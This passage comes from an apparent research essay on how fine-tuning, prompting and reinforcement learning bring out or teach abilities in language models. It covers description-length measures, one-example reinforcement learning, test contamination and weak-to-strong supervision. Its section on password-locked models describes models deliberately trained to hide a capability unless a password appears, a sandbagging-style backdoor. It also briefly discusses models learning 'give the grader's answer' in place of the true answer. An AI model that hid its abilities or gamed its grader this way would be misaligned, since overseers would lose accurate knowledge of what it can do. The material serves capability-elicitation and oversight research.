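Vergara-Browne and colleagues then applied the same methods to models with random weights. With an untrained 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, the best program scored 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. On a test of following instructions, the scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. We can't work out from these scores how many bits pretraining saves, because nobody knows the shortest program that solves such problems without a pretrained model. One obvious candidate would contain a trained model, so it would be billions of bits long.

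The last few points of performance require much longer programs. The larger Olmo 3 could reach 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, so the final six points took nearly 300 times as many bits as everything before them. SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model. After the further training that developers usually give a model before release, programs of about 10,000 bits were enough for nearly the best performance. This may be partly because the further training included the GSM8K training problems.

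Under the bounds, a rule that takes even 4,358 bits to specify would need about 60,000 examples at the tolerances used in the previous section. But the length of one prompt overstates the problem, because an enormous number of prompts with other questions or wording would have worked about as well. The prior weight of a behaviour is the total weight of all the ways to get it, which could be far greater than the weight of any one.

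### Bits learned from the labels

Donoway and colleagues avoid charging for incidental wording by counting only what a model learns from the labels. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a pretrained model and the same list of questions, but only the sender has the answers. The sender transmits the answers one at a time, using a code based on the model's current predictions, in which an expected answer takes few bits and a surprising one takes many. After each answer, both sides train their copies on it. Then

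excess description length = total bits sent − (number of examples × average bits per new example under the final model)

If a model needs 1 bit for the first label, 0.6 for the second, 0.3 for the third and 0.1 for every label after that, the excess is 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2, or 1.6 bits. On a graph of the model's loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same area to define simplicity, so a simple model is one that training reaches quickly. Random labels, which a network can only memorize, give an excess of about zero.

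By this measure, *Bits That Count* found that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. The study covered several model families and tasks ranging from arithmetic to reading comprehension. Its figure of a few bits is consistent with programs of several thousand bits because a program's length includes the questions, while this measure assumes the receiver already has them and doesn't count them.

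The measure doesn't count the information in the choice of questions, which can narrow down the possible rules a great deal, as the question about 91 does in the grader example. If the model considers yes and no equally likely, the label adds at most one bit to the excess, even if it eliminates all but one of a thousand rules and so resolves about ten bits of uncertainty. The measure also depends on the training procedure, since a badly chosen learning rate can make the same ability look harder to bring out.

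### In-context learning as inference

Prompts offer a different kind of evidence, because the weights don't change. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that a model learns from a prompt by inferring which pattern from pretraining the prompt follows. The text within a document is coherent. For example, a short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that recognizes a biography can predict the next word better. Pretraining therefore rewards the model for inferring the hidden pattern, which Xie and colleagues call a concept.

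Now suppose the prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". The best prediction averages over all the concepts the model knows:

p(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

As examples accumulate, the second factor concentrates on the concept that explains them best. By the odds rule from the previous section, the weight of a rival concept relative to the right one changes by a factor of e^(n × r) after n examples. Here r is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability the rival gives an example and the probability the right concept gives it. If the rival predicts the examples less well, r is negative and the rival's relative weight shrinks exponentially with n.

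But prompts differ from ordinary documents. A biography wouldn't normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps are evidence against every concept, including the right one. Xie and colleagues proved that a model can still find the right concept if each example carries more information about it than the jumps obscure. Longer examples help because they contain more information per jump. Some of that information is in the inputs, so the labels aren't all that identifies the task.

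Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial documents with hidden concepts. The networks learned from prompts and did better with more and longer examples, but this ability depended on the concepts being in the training documents. The proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept occurs in it. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a later result that puts an upper limit of log(N)/τ on the error, where N is the number of components in the mixture and τ is the length of the prompt. Like the counting bound, this limit grows with the logarithm of N, so a model that knows a million tasks should need only about twice as long a prompt as one that knows a thousand.

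### Wrong labels in the prompt

If the inputs and the format already identify the task, wrong labels in the prompt should do little harm. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reports this result for six language models, the largest being GPT-3. Each prompt had 16 worked examples from one of 26 datasets, which covered tasks such as judging sentiment or detecting hate speech. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

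Other changes to the prompt hurt performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most cases. Replacing the possible labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. Using more than eight examples hardly improved the results, whether the labels were right or wrong. The models seem to have used the prompt to work out what sort of text and answer to expect, and to have relied on pretraining for the rule connecting the two.

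That result fits a small space of generalizations well, but it has limits. A random label on a yes/no question is right half the time, so these prompts were less misleading than they may sound. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points on classification, though it still did better than without examples. Some of the models were barely better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so their scores had little room to fall. All the tasks were also familiar, so the models almost certainly had expectations about them already.

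When labels have no meaning from pretraining, a model has to use the way the examples pair them with inputs. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, 2022) tested a language model with 70 billion weights on prompts that assigned nonsense words to combinations of colours and shapes. The model mostly answered with one of the nonsense words from the prompt, and its choice depended on which feature predicted the label in the examples. This fits the division of labour that Yang, Cho and Inoue found among attention heads.

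Some evidence also conflicts with the Bayesian account. The survey reports that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can learn kinds of functions from a prompt that their pretraining never included, which goes beyond choosing among known concepts. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models fail a test that any Bayesian learner should pass when the order of the examples carries no information. If the learner generates the next example itself and adds it to the evidence, its predictions shouldn't change on average, because it has learned nothing new. Language models' predictions do drift in this test. Bayesian inference is therefore probably best treated as an approximation of how these models learn, and precise odds calculated from it deserve some suspicion.

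### Generalizing from the prompt and from the weights

A model can generalize differently from the same examples depending on whether they appear in its prompt or its fine-tuning data. Chan and colleagues designed a test for this. Suppose a red circle and a red square are both labelled "dax", a blue square is labelled "wug", and the learner must label a blue circle. A learner that looks for the simplest rule will answer "wug", because colour alone is enough to determine the label. A learner that compares the blue circle with each earlier example will favour neither label, because the blue circle is equally similar to the red circle and the blue square.

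Small transformers that Chan and colleagues trained from scratch relied almost entirely on rules when the examples were in their training data, and almost entirely on similarity when the examples were in the prompt. A 70-billion-weight language model was partly rule-based even with examples in the prompt, while a version with 1 billion weights relied almost entirely on similarity. Small transformers also became rule-based with examples in the prompt after training on sequences that required it, so training on language may have the same effect on large models.

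Chan and colleagues didn't test how the large language model generalizes from its weights, because they would have had to control its training data. We don't know how much generalizing from the weights differs from generalizing from the prompt in such models. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a behaviour with a large prior weight in the prompt has an equally large one in fine-tuning.

### Small updates and unintended rules

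All these measurements define success as a score on test questions, so two rules that give the same answers get the same score. Even if the 13 numbers in Qwen2.5 mostly selected "write out a longer solution", they would still count as a small update for solving maths problems. Donoway and colleagues also warn that models learn the format of an answer quickly, so a large early improvement may only mean that the model has stopped phrasing its answers in a way that the test marks as wrong. They recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

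Testing a fine-tuned model on other subjects gives some idea of what its update has selected. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their models on the three subjects it hadn't been trained on. The model trained on maths had a guaranteed gain of about 26 points on general-knowledge questions, so its update evidently changed something broader than its handling of maths. The model trained on database queries had no guaranteed gain on maths, although the two updates were almost the same size.

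To predict which rule a model will adopt, a developer would need to know how long the descriptions of the intended rule and its rivals are in that model. Each bit of difference doubles the initial odds in favor of the shorter rule. If "give the grader's answer" takes ten fewer bits to specify than "give the true answer", it starts with about a thousand times the weight, however short both descriptions are.

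## How few examples bring out an ability the model already has?

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, measured how much pretraining on language helps a network learn to calculate with zero. They compared two networks of 124 million weights each, the size of the smallest GPT-2. One started from random weights, while the other had first learned to predict English web text with mathematical symbols and nearly all digits removed. Both then trained on 10,000 short sums, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. The symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers like 10 or 20, so neither network had to add zero, subtract it or give it as an answer.

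Neither network could do these things afterwards. In one of Zeng and colleagues' runs, about three quarters of the wrong answers to sums containing a zero would have been right if zero had meant 4 or 5. The network apparently treated the unfamiliar digit as a typical one.

They then mixed some sums involving zero into the training data. With 64 of them, the pretrained network got more than 60% of the test sums right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. The other network learned too, but needed more examples. To estimate the difference, Zeng and colleagues took the pretrained network's accuracy at each number of examples they had tried. They then interpolated between the other network's results to find how many examples it would have needed for the same accuracy:

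saving = 1 − (examples needed with pretraining) / (examples needed without it)

The average saving was 48.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41.2% to 55.9% over five runs.

So pretraining roughly halved the number of examples the network needed. The web text contained words such as "nothing", but nobody checked whether the network connected them with the digit 0. This reduction may depend on notation. When Zeng and colleagues wrote the answers backwards, the pretrained network still did better for most numbers of examples, but apparently by less. Even with pretraining, the network had to learn what zero does, and learning this well took hundreds of examples.

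### A thousand examples for a chatbot

Turning a pretrained model into a chatbot may require much less learning. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) originally proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis mentioned in the previous section. In their version, a model mainly learns which style and format to use with people after pretraining. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough.

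"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning LLaMA, a model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 prompts with good responses. Three quarters of these examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Human raters compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged its response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and they tended to prefer it to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The researchers also ran a separate experiment with a smaller LLaMA. Using up to 16 times as many examples from one website did not improve its responses, but more varied prompts and better-written answers did.

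LIMA's 1,000 fine-tuning examples were all single exchanges. It could still hold a longer conversation, but it failed at 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 example conversations and repeated the fine-tuning, it failed at only 1 of 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%. These figures are rough because they come from only ten test conversations. Still, 30 conversations can't teach a network to converse from scratch, so LIMA must already have had most of that ability.

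Human preference is a poor measure of some abilities, however. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, the school maths problems from the previous section. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of new GSM8K problems right, and the maths copy got 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84% of the time.

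Raghavendra and colleagues also found that accuracy kept rising as they added examples for a task. It roughly followed a power law,

accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

where D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplied accuracy by about the same factor. When they sorted the mistakes, they found that errors of format had largely levelled off after 100 examples, while errors of reasoning kept falling with thousands.

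One study tested Llama 3's knowledge with 100 news events from after its training data ended, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. Copies of the model that had already been fine-tuned on multi-step reasoning were better at learning and using these facts. The facts had to come from the new data, so a model's knowledge is not limited to what it learned in pretraining.

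The maths results are harder to interpret. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in three already has the ability in some sense, and further examples may only make it more reliable. The 545-byte program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for GSM8K also suggests that the model already had much of the ability, though they used a newer and larger one. To find out how many examples it takes to bring out an ability, we need a model that we know has it.

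### Abilities behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, deliberately hid an ability in models with about 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a much weaker model. The models seemed incompetent without the password, but the researchers could measure the hidden ability by adding the password to the prompt. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers to prompts without the password and counted how many answers it took to restore performance.

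Fine-tuning on a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in programming and competition maths. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full solution gives the model more information than a one-letter answer and is harder to memorize. A choice among four options conveys at most two bits, whereas a solution of several lines can make it clear that the developer wants competent work. Putting worked examples in the prompt did not restore performance, so fine-tuning can bring out abilities that few-shot prompting does not.

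Demonstrations from one area of maths restored performance in the others. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked both programming and maths in one model, demonstrations from one subject also helped unlock the other, sometimes even when the two had different passwords. A maths solution contains almost no information about how to write a program, so the programming ability must have already been in the model. They interpret this to mean that training picks up the concept "answer correctly" more readily than "answer correctly in this subject".

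Poor demonstrations restored less of the hidden ability. When the answers came from Llama 7B, which often got the problems wrong, the locked models became better than Llama 7B but usually stayed well below the level of their hidden ability. Adding more of these answers did not bring them up to that level, so one good solution restored more than hundreds of mediocre ones.

These models are probably easier to unlock than a model with a naturally hidden ability. In most cases, the researchers had trained them to do the task well with the password, which may have made good performance unusually salient. The lock was also simple, since the models only had to check for a password. In a toy version with small networks, Greenblatt and colleagues built the lock in from the start instead of adding it by fine-tuning. Those networks took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the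 number was still small.

### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but the model has to come up with good answers itself. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a maths model with 1.5 billion weights, on a single geometry problem. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

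Another problem, which they studied more closely, asks how fast the wind must blow to exert a given pressure on a sail. Training on it alone gave a score of 72.8%. Before training, the model already gave the correct answer, about 12.7, in 58% of its attempts, and the official answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong. The problem therefore probably taught the model little mathematics.

At each training step the model wrote 1,024 solutions to the problem, in groups of eight, and a program gave each a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the official one and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then computed

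advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

and made solutions with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight solutions are right, or all eight wrong, they all have the same reward and the group provides no signal. Training ran for well over a thousand steps, so "one example" here means one question and more than a million attempts at it.

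After 100 training steps, the model solved the sail problem almost every time, but its scores on the test problems kept improving long after that. Eventually its solutions to the sail problem became multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, while its solutions to the test problems remained readable and accurate.

Wang and colleagues chose their problems by first training the model on all 1,209 and ranking them by how much its success rate on each varied during training. Most of the individual problems they tried gave gains of around 30 points, including some near the bottom of the ranking. This suggests that the gains didn't depend on information from the other problems entering through the ranking. The clear exceptions were a problem with a wrong official answer and one that was too hard for the model.

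### How much of the gain is format?

Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out what the training had changed.

| What the model received | MATH500 | Average of six maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1,209 problems, reward for correct answers | 73.6% | 35.9% |
| Sail problem, reward for correct answers | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| Sail problem, reward for any readable final answer | 65.4% | 29.2% |
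| Sail problem, no reward, only a push towards varied output | 63.4% | 25.0% |
| Sail problem and a solution in the prompt, no training | 59.0% | 25.5% |

Rewarding the model for giving a readable final answer, right or wrong, produced 80% of the gain on MATH500 and two thirds of the average gain. Before training, only about 60% of the model's responses had a final answer in the required box, and about 40% ended in repetition. A lot of the improvement evidently came from getting the model to finish its responses.

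When Wang and colleagues had a second model judge whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere, the rise was the same, from 36% to 75%, so the model had not just been writing correct answers in the wrong place. A model that stops repeating itself and completes its calculation will reach more correct answers. Whether we call that better format or better reasoning is partly a matter of definition, but either way the model has changed how it uses the mathematics it already knows.

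The remaining seven points on MATH500 depended on rewarding correct answers. Rewarding a wrong answer did more harm than rewarding nothing. When Wang and colleagues changed the official answer to 4, which the model could learn to produce, its best MATH500 score was 57.0%. When they changed it to a huge number that the model never guessed, and so was never rewarded for, its best score was 64.4%.

For the 7-billion-weight version of the model, putting the sail problem and a solution in the prompt raised the MATH500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after reinforcement learning on that problem. Prompting alone therefore gave most of the gain from training. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion weights, gained much less from reinforcement learning, rising from 40.8% to 45.8% with the sail problem and to 43.2% with all 1,209 problems.

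### Did the models already know the test questions?

Qwen models may also have seen the test questions in pretraining. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, checked this by giving Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each question and asking it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word for 21% of the MATH500 questions, compared with 4% for a Llama model. Even random rewards can improve Qwen's maths scores, and another group attributes this mainly to the same kind of leak. If leaks also explain the gains from one-problem training, the training may have brought out memorized answers.

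Wu and colleagues disagree, because they found similar effects on questions that the models didn't seem to have seen. They repeated the one-problem experiment with two models, on maths and on several collections of logic puzzles:

| Model and test | Before training | One problem | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, made-up operations | 27.2% | 69.2% | 82.4% |
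| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% |

The second row shows a test that requires the model to apply newly defined mathematical operations. Neither model could complete any of the test's questions from memory, yet Qwen gained 42 points after training on one problem. A large gain therefore doesn't require leaked test questions. Format could still account for much of the gain, because the training problem was a logic puzzle that Qwen failed at every initial attempt. Qwen would therefore have received little or no useful reward at first.

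For the same reason, the failure on SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of puzzle, is not quite a fair test of one-example learning. Wu and colleagues therefore tried two easier puzzles, one that Qwen initially solved in 5 of 16 attempts and one that it solved in 1 of 16. Qwen soon learned to solve them and got better at other puzzles of the same type, but not at puzzles of other types. Each type of logic puzzle seems to have needed its own examples, whereas a single maths problem improved Qwen's maths generally.

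### One question can contain a lot of information

Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, also found that reinforcement learning on one question keeps improving a model for more than a thousand updates. They compared it with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own solutions and a stronger teacher model gives feedback throughout each one, rather than only at the end. Distillation on the same question improved the student more than twice as much. The reward becomes less informative once the student can solve the question, but the teacher can still guide the student.

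*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which distillation on one question closed 69% of the gap between student and teacher and achieved 87% of the gain from the full set of questions. The student's attempts at that question covered about 70% of the kinds of situation that arise in training on the full set, so the teacher could give it most of the guidance it needed.

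The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how much information a model has received. A teacher that comments on thousands of attempts at a single question could pass on a good deal that the student never knew. To infer from a few examples that the model already had an ability, we also have to limit what each example can contain.

### Selecting and teaching

Examples that bring out an ability the model already has only need to show which of its abilities is wanted. The number needed depends on the model's prior and on how informative each example is, not on how complicated the ability is. For instance, one maths solution can help bring out programming ability. Teaching a new ability requires examples that supply its content. A model can't learn who had the most-streamed song of 2023 from any number of maths solutions, and learning a hundred new facts requires examples that contain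 all hundred.

Most fine-tuning probably does some of both. In Raghavendra and colleagues' maths experiment, the first hundred examples were largely enough for the model to learn the format, but its reasoning kept improving with thousands more. A single figure for the number of examples needed would hide this difference.

Experimenters can test whether a model improves on material the examples don't cover, as the locked models did when demonstrations in one subject restored their performance in another. Such broad improvement points to selection of an existing ability, while improvement only on the type of problem in the examples points more towards teaching. Experimenters can also run the same training on a network that lacks the ability, as Zeng and colleagues did with their network without pretraining, and try rewarding format alone. If that works nearly as well as rewarding correct answers,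 the correctness of the answers contributed little.

Another check is to let the model try each problem many times before training. Wu and colleagues use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The result is then averaged over all the problems. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in fifty looks hopeless on a single try, but its pass@64 is about 73%. Wu and colleagues found that one-problem training worked where pass@k was already high and failed where it was low, while training on the full set of correct answers worked in both cases. The test suits problems with open-ended answers. On yes/no questions, a model that guesses at random will soon get a high pass@k without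 knowing anything.

Measuring pass@k again after training shows whether the model can now solve problems it couldn't solve before. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports such a test on Qwen3-14B after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on maths. The model's success rate on a single attempt rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64, the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts, fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had only 30 problems, so that drop is one problem and could easily be chance. But the training didn't noticeably extend what the model could solve, as expected if it was mostly selecting among solutions the model could already produce.

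A low pass@k does not prove that an ability is absent. Greenblatt and colleagues locked some models with a password, so that they produced random text without it. Reinforcement learning failed on these models because they never produced anything worth rewarding, even though they still had the ability. When repeated attempts produce no correct answer, fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations is a better test, since it doesn't require the model to find one by itself.

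## Can a strong model learn a task from a weaker supervisor's labels?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a stronger model outperforms the weaker supervisor that supplied its labels. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models became better than the weaker model whose answers they had trained on. This kind of generalization bears directly on the weak-signal claim, because the labels are plentiful but flawed.

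### The 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They had no such systems to test in 2023, so they let a small model stand in for the person and a large one for the system. For each task they took three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Let the supervisor label a fresh set of examples, and fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels. This model is the student.
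3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, meaning what the large model can do with good supervision.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had been through pretraining only. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Burns and colleagues scored all three models against the true answers and calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

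PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. The PGR would be 0 for a student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, and 1 for a student that did as well as it would have with correct labels. A high PGR doesn't imply high accuracy. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 65%, a student that gets 64% right has a PGR of 0.8.

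### Language, chess and human preferences

Results varied considerably between tasks. On 22 language data sets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, the students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was many orders of magnitude smaller. The largest students often recovered more than 50%. The share recovered rose with the size of both the student and the supervisor, which is encouraging for supervising ever larger models.

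On chess puzzles, where the models had to find the best move, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, the PGR fell as the student grew. Some students trained on labels from very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

The third task was reward modelling, or predicting which of two chatbot responses a person would prefer. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots, so this task is the closest of the three to the practical problem. It also had the worst results, with students usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

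Burns and colleagues tried crossing large gaps between supervisor and student in several small steps. A small model supervised a slightly larger one, which then labelled data for the next, and so on up to the largest. This helped considerably in chess, where small gaps had worked much better than large ones, but only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

### Students copy some of the mistakes

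The students must have copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, because they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. In reward modelling with a large gap between the models, the student's accuracy on the true answers rose at first, then began to fall well before it had gone through the training data once. Since the student was still seeing new examples, it was overfitting to the supervisor's pattern of errors rather than memorizing particular examples over repeated passes, as usually happens in overfitting.

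On language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end, but finding that moment takes true labels. A developer without true labels could stop when the student best matches the supervisor's labels on held-out examples, but this left the PGR 10 points lower than stopping at the best moment would have.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. This is surprising because a larger network has more capacity to fit any pattern, including mistakes, and the training rewarded it for doing so. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data, which would partly explain the students' correct answers.

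### The confidence loss

To discourage imitation, Burns and colleagues changed the training objective so that the student could hold on to its own answer when it disagreed with the supervisor. The ordinary objective is cross-entropy (CE), which penalizes the student according to how little probability it gives the label. The new one adds a second term:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer)

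The student's own answer here is its current prediction rounded to yes or no. The formula amounts to training on a weighted average of this answer and the supervisor's. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.9, and α is 0.75. The ordinary target would be 0.3, which pushes the student towards "no". The averaged target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so the student keeps its answer.

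Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, which presumably lets the student learn the task from the weak labels before its own answers begin to influence training. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, they agreed with the true answers more often than with the weak labels.

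The method strengthens whatever the student already tends to answer, whether or not it is correct. It made small students slightly worse, and it sometimes hurt when the student and supervisor were close in size. The rounding also relied on knowing that about half the answers should be yes, so the method suits questions with a few possible answers better than open-ended writing. Several more conventional remedies for bad labels failed, including stronger penalties on large weights. Training only on the labels that the supervisor was most confident about helped when around 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were.

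### Does the student already represent the task?

If weak labels only select something the student already represents, the correct answers should be fairly easy to read from its activations. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes on some of the language tasks. A probe trained with correct labels on the original model's activations was right 72% of the time on average, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The model therefore represented much of what it needed, but not all of it in a form a linear probe could use.

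They then fine-tuned the model on *weak* labels before training the probe on its activations, again with correct labels. The probe was now right 78% of the time, which closes 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%. It was also noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned model's own answers. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, even though the model's answers still reflected some of the flaws. A developer can't use this method directly, since the probe needs correct labels, but the result suggests that the remaining errors came partly from the last step between representation and answer.

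Salience, or how easily the model can draw a concept from its representations, may also explain some of the trouble with reward modelling. Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, without labels showing which responses people preferred. This raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points. When they also stopped training at the ideal moment, the PGR reached 30% to 40%.

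Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how the effect changes during pretraining. They took 154 published snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved throughout pretraining, and trained each on preference labels from a model with about a billion weights. The early snapshots, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, failed to surpass the supervisor, but later ones did, and their accuracy eventually levelled off.

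A linear probe's accuracy on a pretraining snapshot predicted how well that snapshot would learn the task from weak labels, and on one data set it explained about 90% of the variation. Some of this correlation is expected, because Yao and colleagues' students were themselves linear classifiers on top of frozen models. The finding that learning from weak labels depends on pretraining is more robust. With the same labels, the same network fails early in pretraining and succeeds later, so the labels alone can't account for the improvement.

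### The prior against the labels

The research group EleutherAI interprets these results in Bayesian terms, much as in the grader example. In this interpretation, weak-to-strong generalization occurs as long as the student's prior in favour of the truth outweighs the labels' evidence for the supervisor's rough rules.

A worked case shows how long that might last. Suppose 80% of the labels are correct, and compare two hypotheses:

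- **Truth:** the labels are the true answers with one in five wrong, so a correct label has probability 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2.
- **Imitation:** the labels are what this supervisor would answer, so every label has probability 0.99, right or wrong.

By the odds rule, a correct label costs truth ln(0.99/0.8), or 0.21, and a wrong one costs it ln(0.99/0.2), or 1.60. The units are nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits, and each nat changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. Even correct labels count slightly against truth, because imitation predicted them with more confidence. The average cost per label is

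0.8 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 1.60 ≈ 0.49 nats

Now suppose the initial odds favor truth over imitation by 100 nats, or about 3 × 10⁴³ to one. Imitation becomes equally likely after 100/0.49, or about 204, labels. Squaring the initial odds would only double that number, to about 408.

Burns and colleagues trained their chess students on 50,000 puzzles. If real students behaved like this, we would expect imitation to have won easily in many of the experiments. For the truth to remain favored after even 10,000 labels, at 0.49 nats each, it would need an initial advantage of about 4,900 nats, or 7,000 bits. An advantage that large may not be absurd, because "Answer as this particular small network would" depends on the peculiarities of one network and could take thousands of bits to specify.

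The figure of 0.99 is the more likely weak point in the calculation. If the student can assign its supervisor's labels a geometric mean probability of only 0.65, truth loses 0.07 nats per label and stays ahead for about 1,400 labels. Below about 0.61, truth gains with every label. How easily the student can model its supervisor's mistakes therefore matters at least as much as the number of mistakes. This agrees with the finding that larger students, which copied fewer mistakes, also recovered more of the gap on language tasks.

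EleutherAI repeated the experiment with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 with half a billion weights as the supervisor and Llama 3 with 8 billion as the student. All the models were almost perfect on 4 of the 25 language data sets, which left no gap between supervisor and student to recover. The student outperformed its supervisor on all of the other 21.

Attempts to strengthen the prior were less successful. In one, the student relabeled its own training data and a fresh copy was trained on the new labels. This did not consistently help, and EleutherAI points out that after many rounds the student might converge on whatever rule is most salient to it, whether or not that rule is related to the task. Methods that used probes to correct or discard suspicious labels mostly did worse than ordinary training. The confidence loss beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 data sets, but the average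 improvement was too small and uneven to be statistically significant. Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit from this loss with models of about these sizes. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training on weak labels may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about such tasks.

### Mistakes the student cannot fit

In the Bayesian interpretation, the student could learn either to imitate its supervisor or to answer correctly, and it starts with a different prior probability for each. Several other theories start from the possibility that the student cannot reproduce its supervisor's mistakes at all.

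Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive the improvement from the student's failure to fit the labels. They call this failure the misfit. Their setting is predicting a number, with error measured as the average squared difference. Picture every rule the student can learn as a point on a flat surface, with the supervisor's rule somewhere above it. Training moves the student to the nearest point on the surface, directly below the supervisor. If the true rule also lies on the surface, the three points form a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

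supervisor's error = student's error + misfit

The student's improvement over its supervisor therefore equals its misfit, the amount by which it fails to match the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the student's closest fit to the labels is still off by 4, the student's true error is 6. If the student fits the labels perfectly, it gains nothing. If the rules the student can learn form a curved surface, the gain is at least the misfit, provided that the student can also learn any blend of two of those rules.

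A student that trains only its last layer satisfies that condition. It is harder to guarantee that the true rule lies on the surface, and if it doesn't, a student may misfit the labels simply because it is bad at the task. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version with an added error term for students that can only come close to the true rule. In their experiments on artificial data and on predicting properties of molecules, the gain was close to the misfit.

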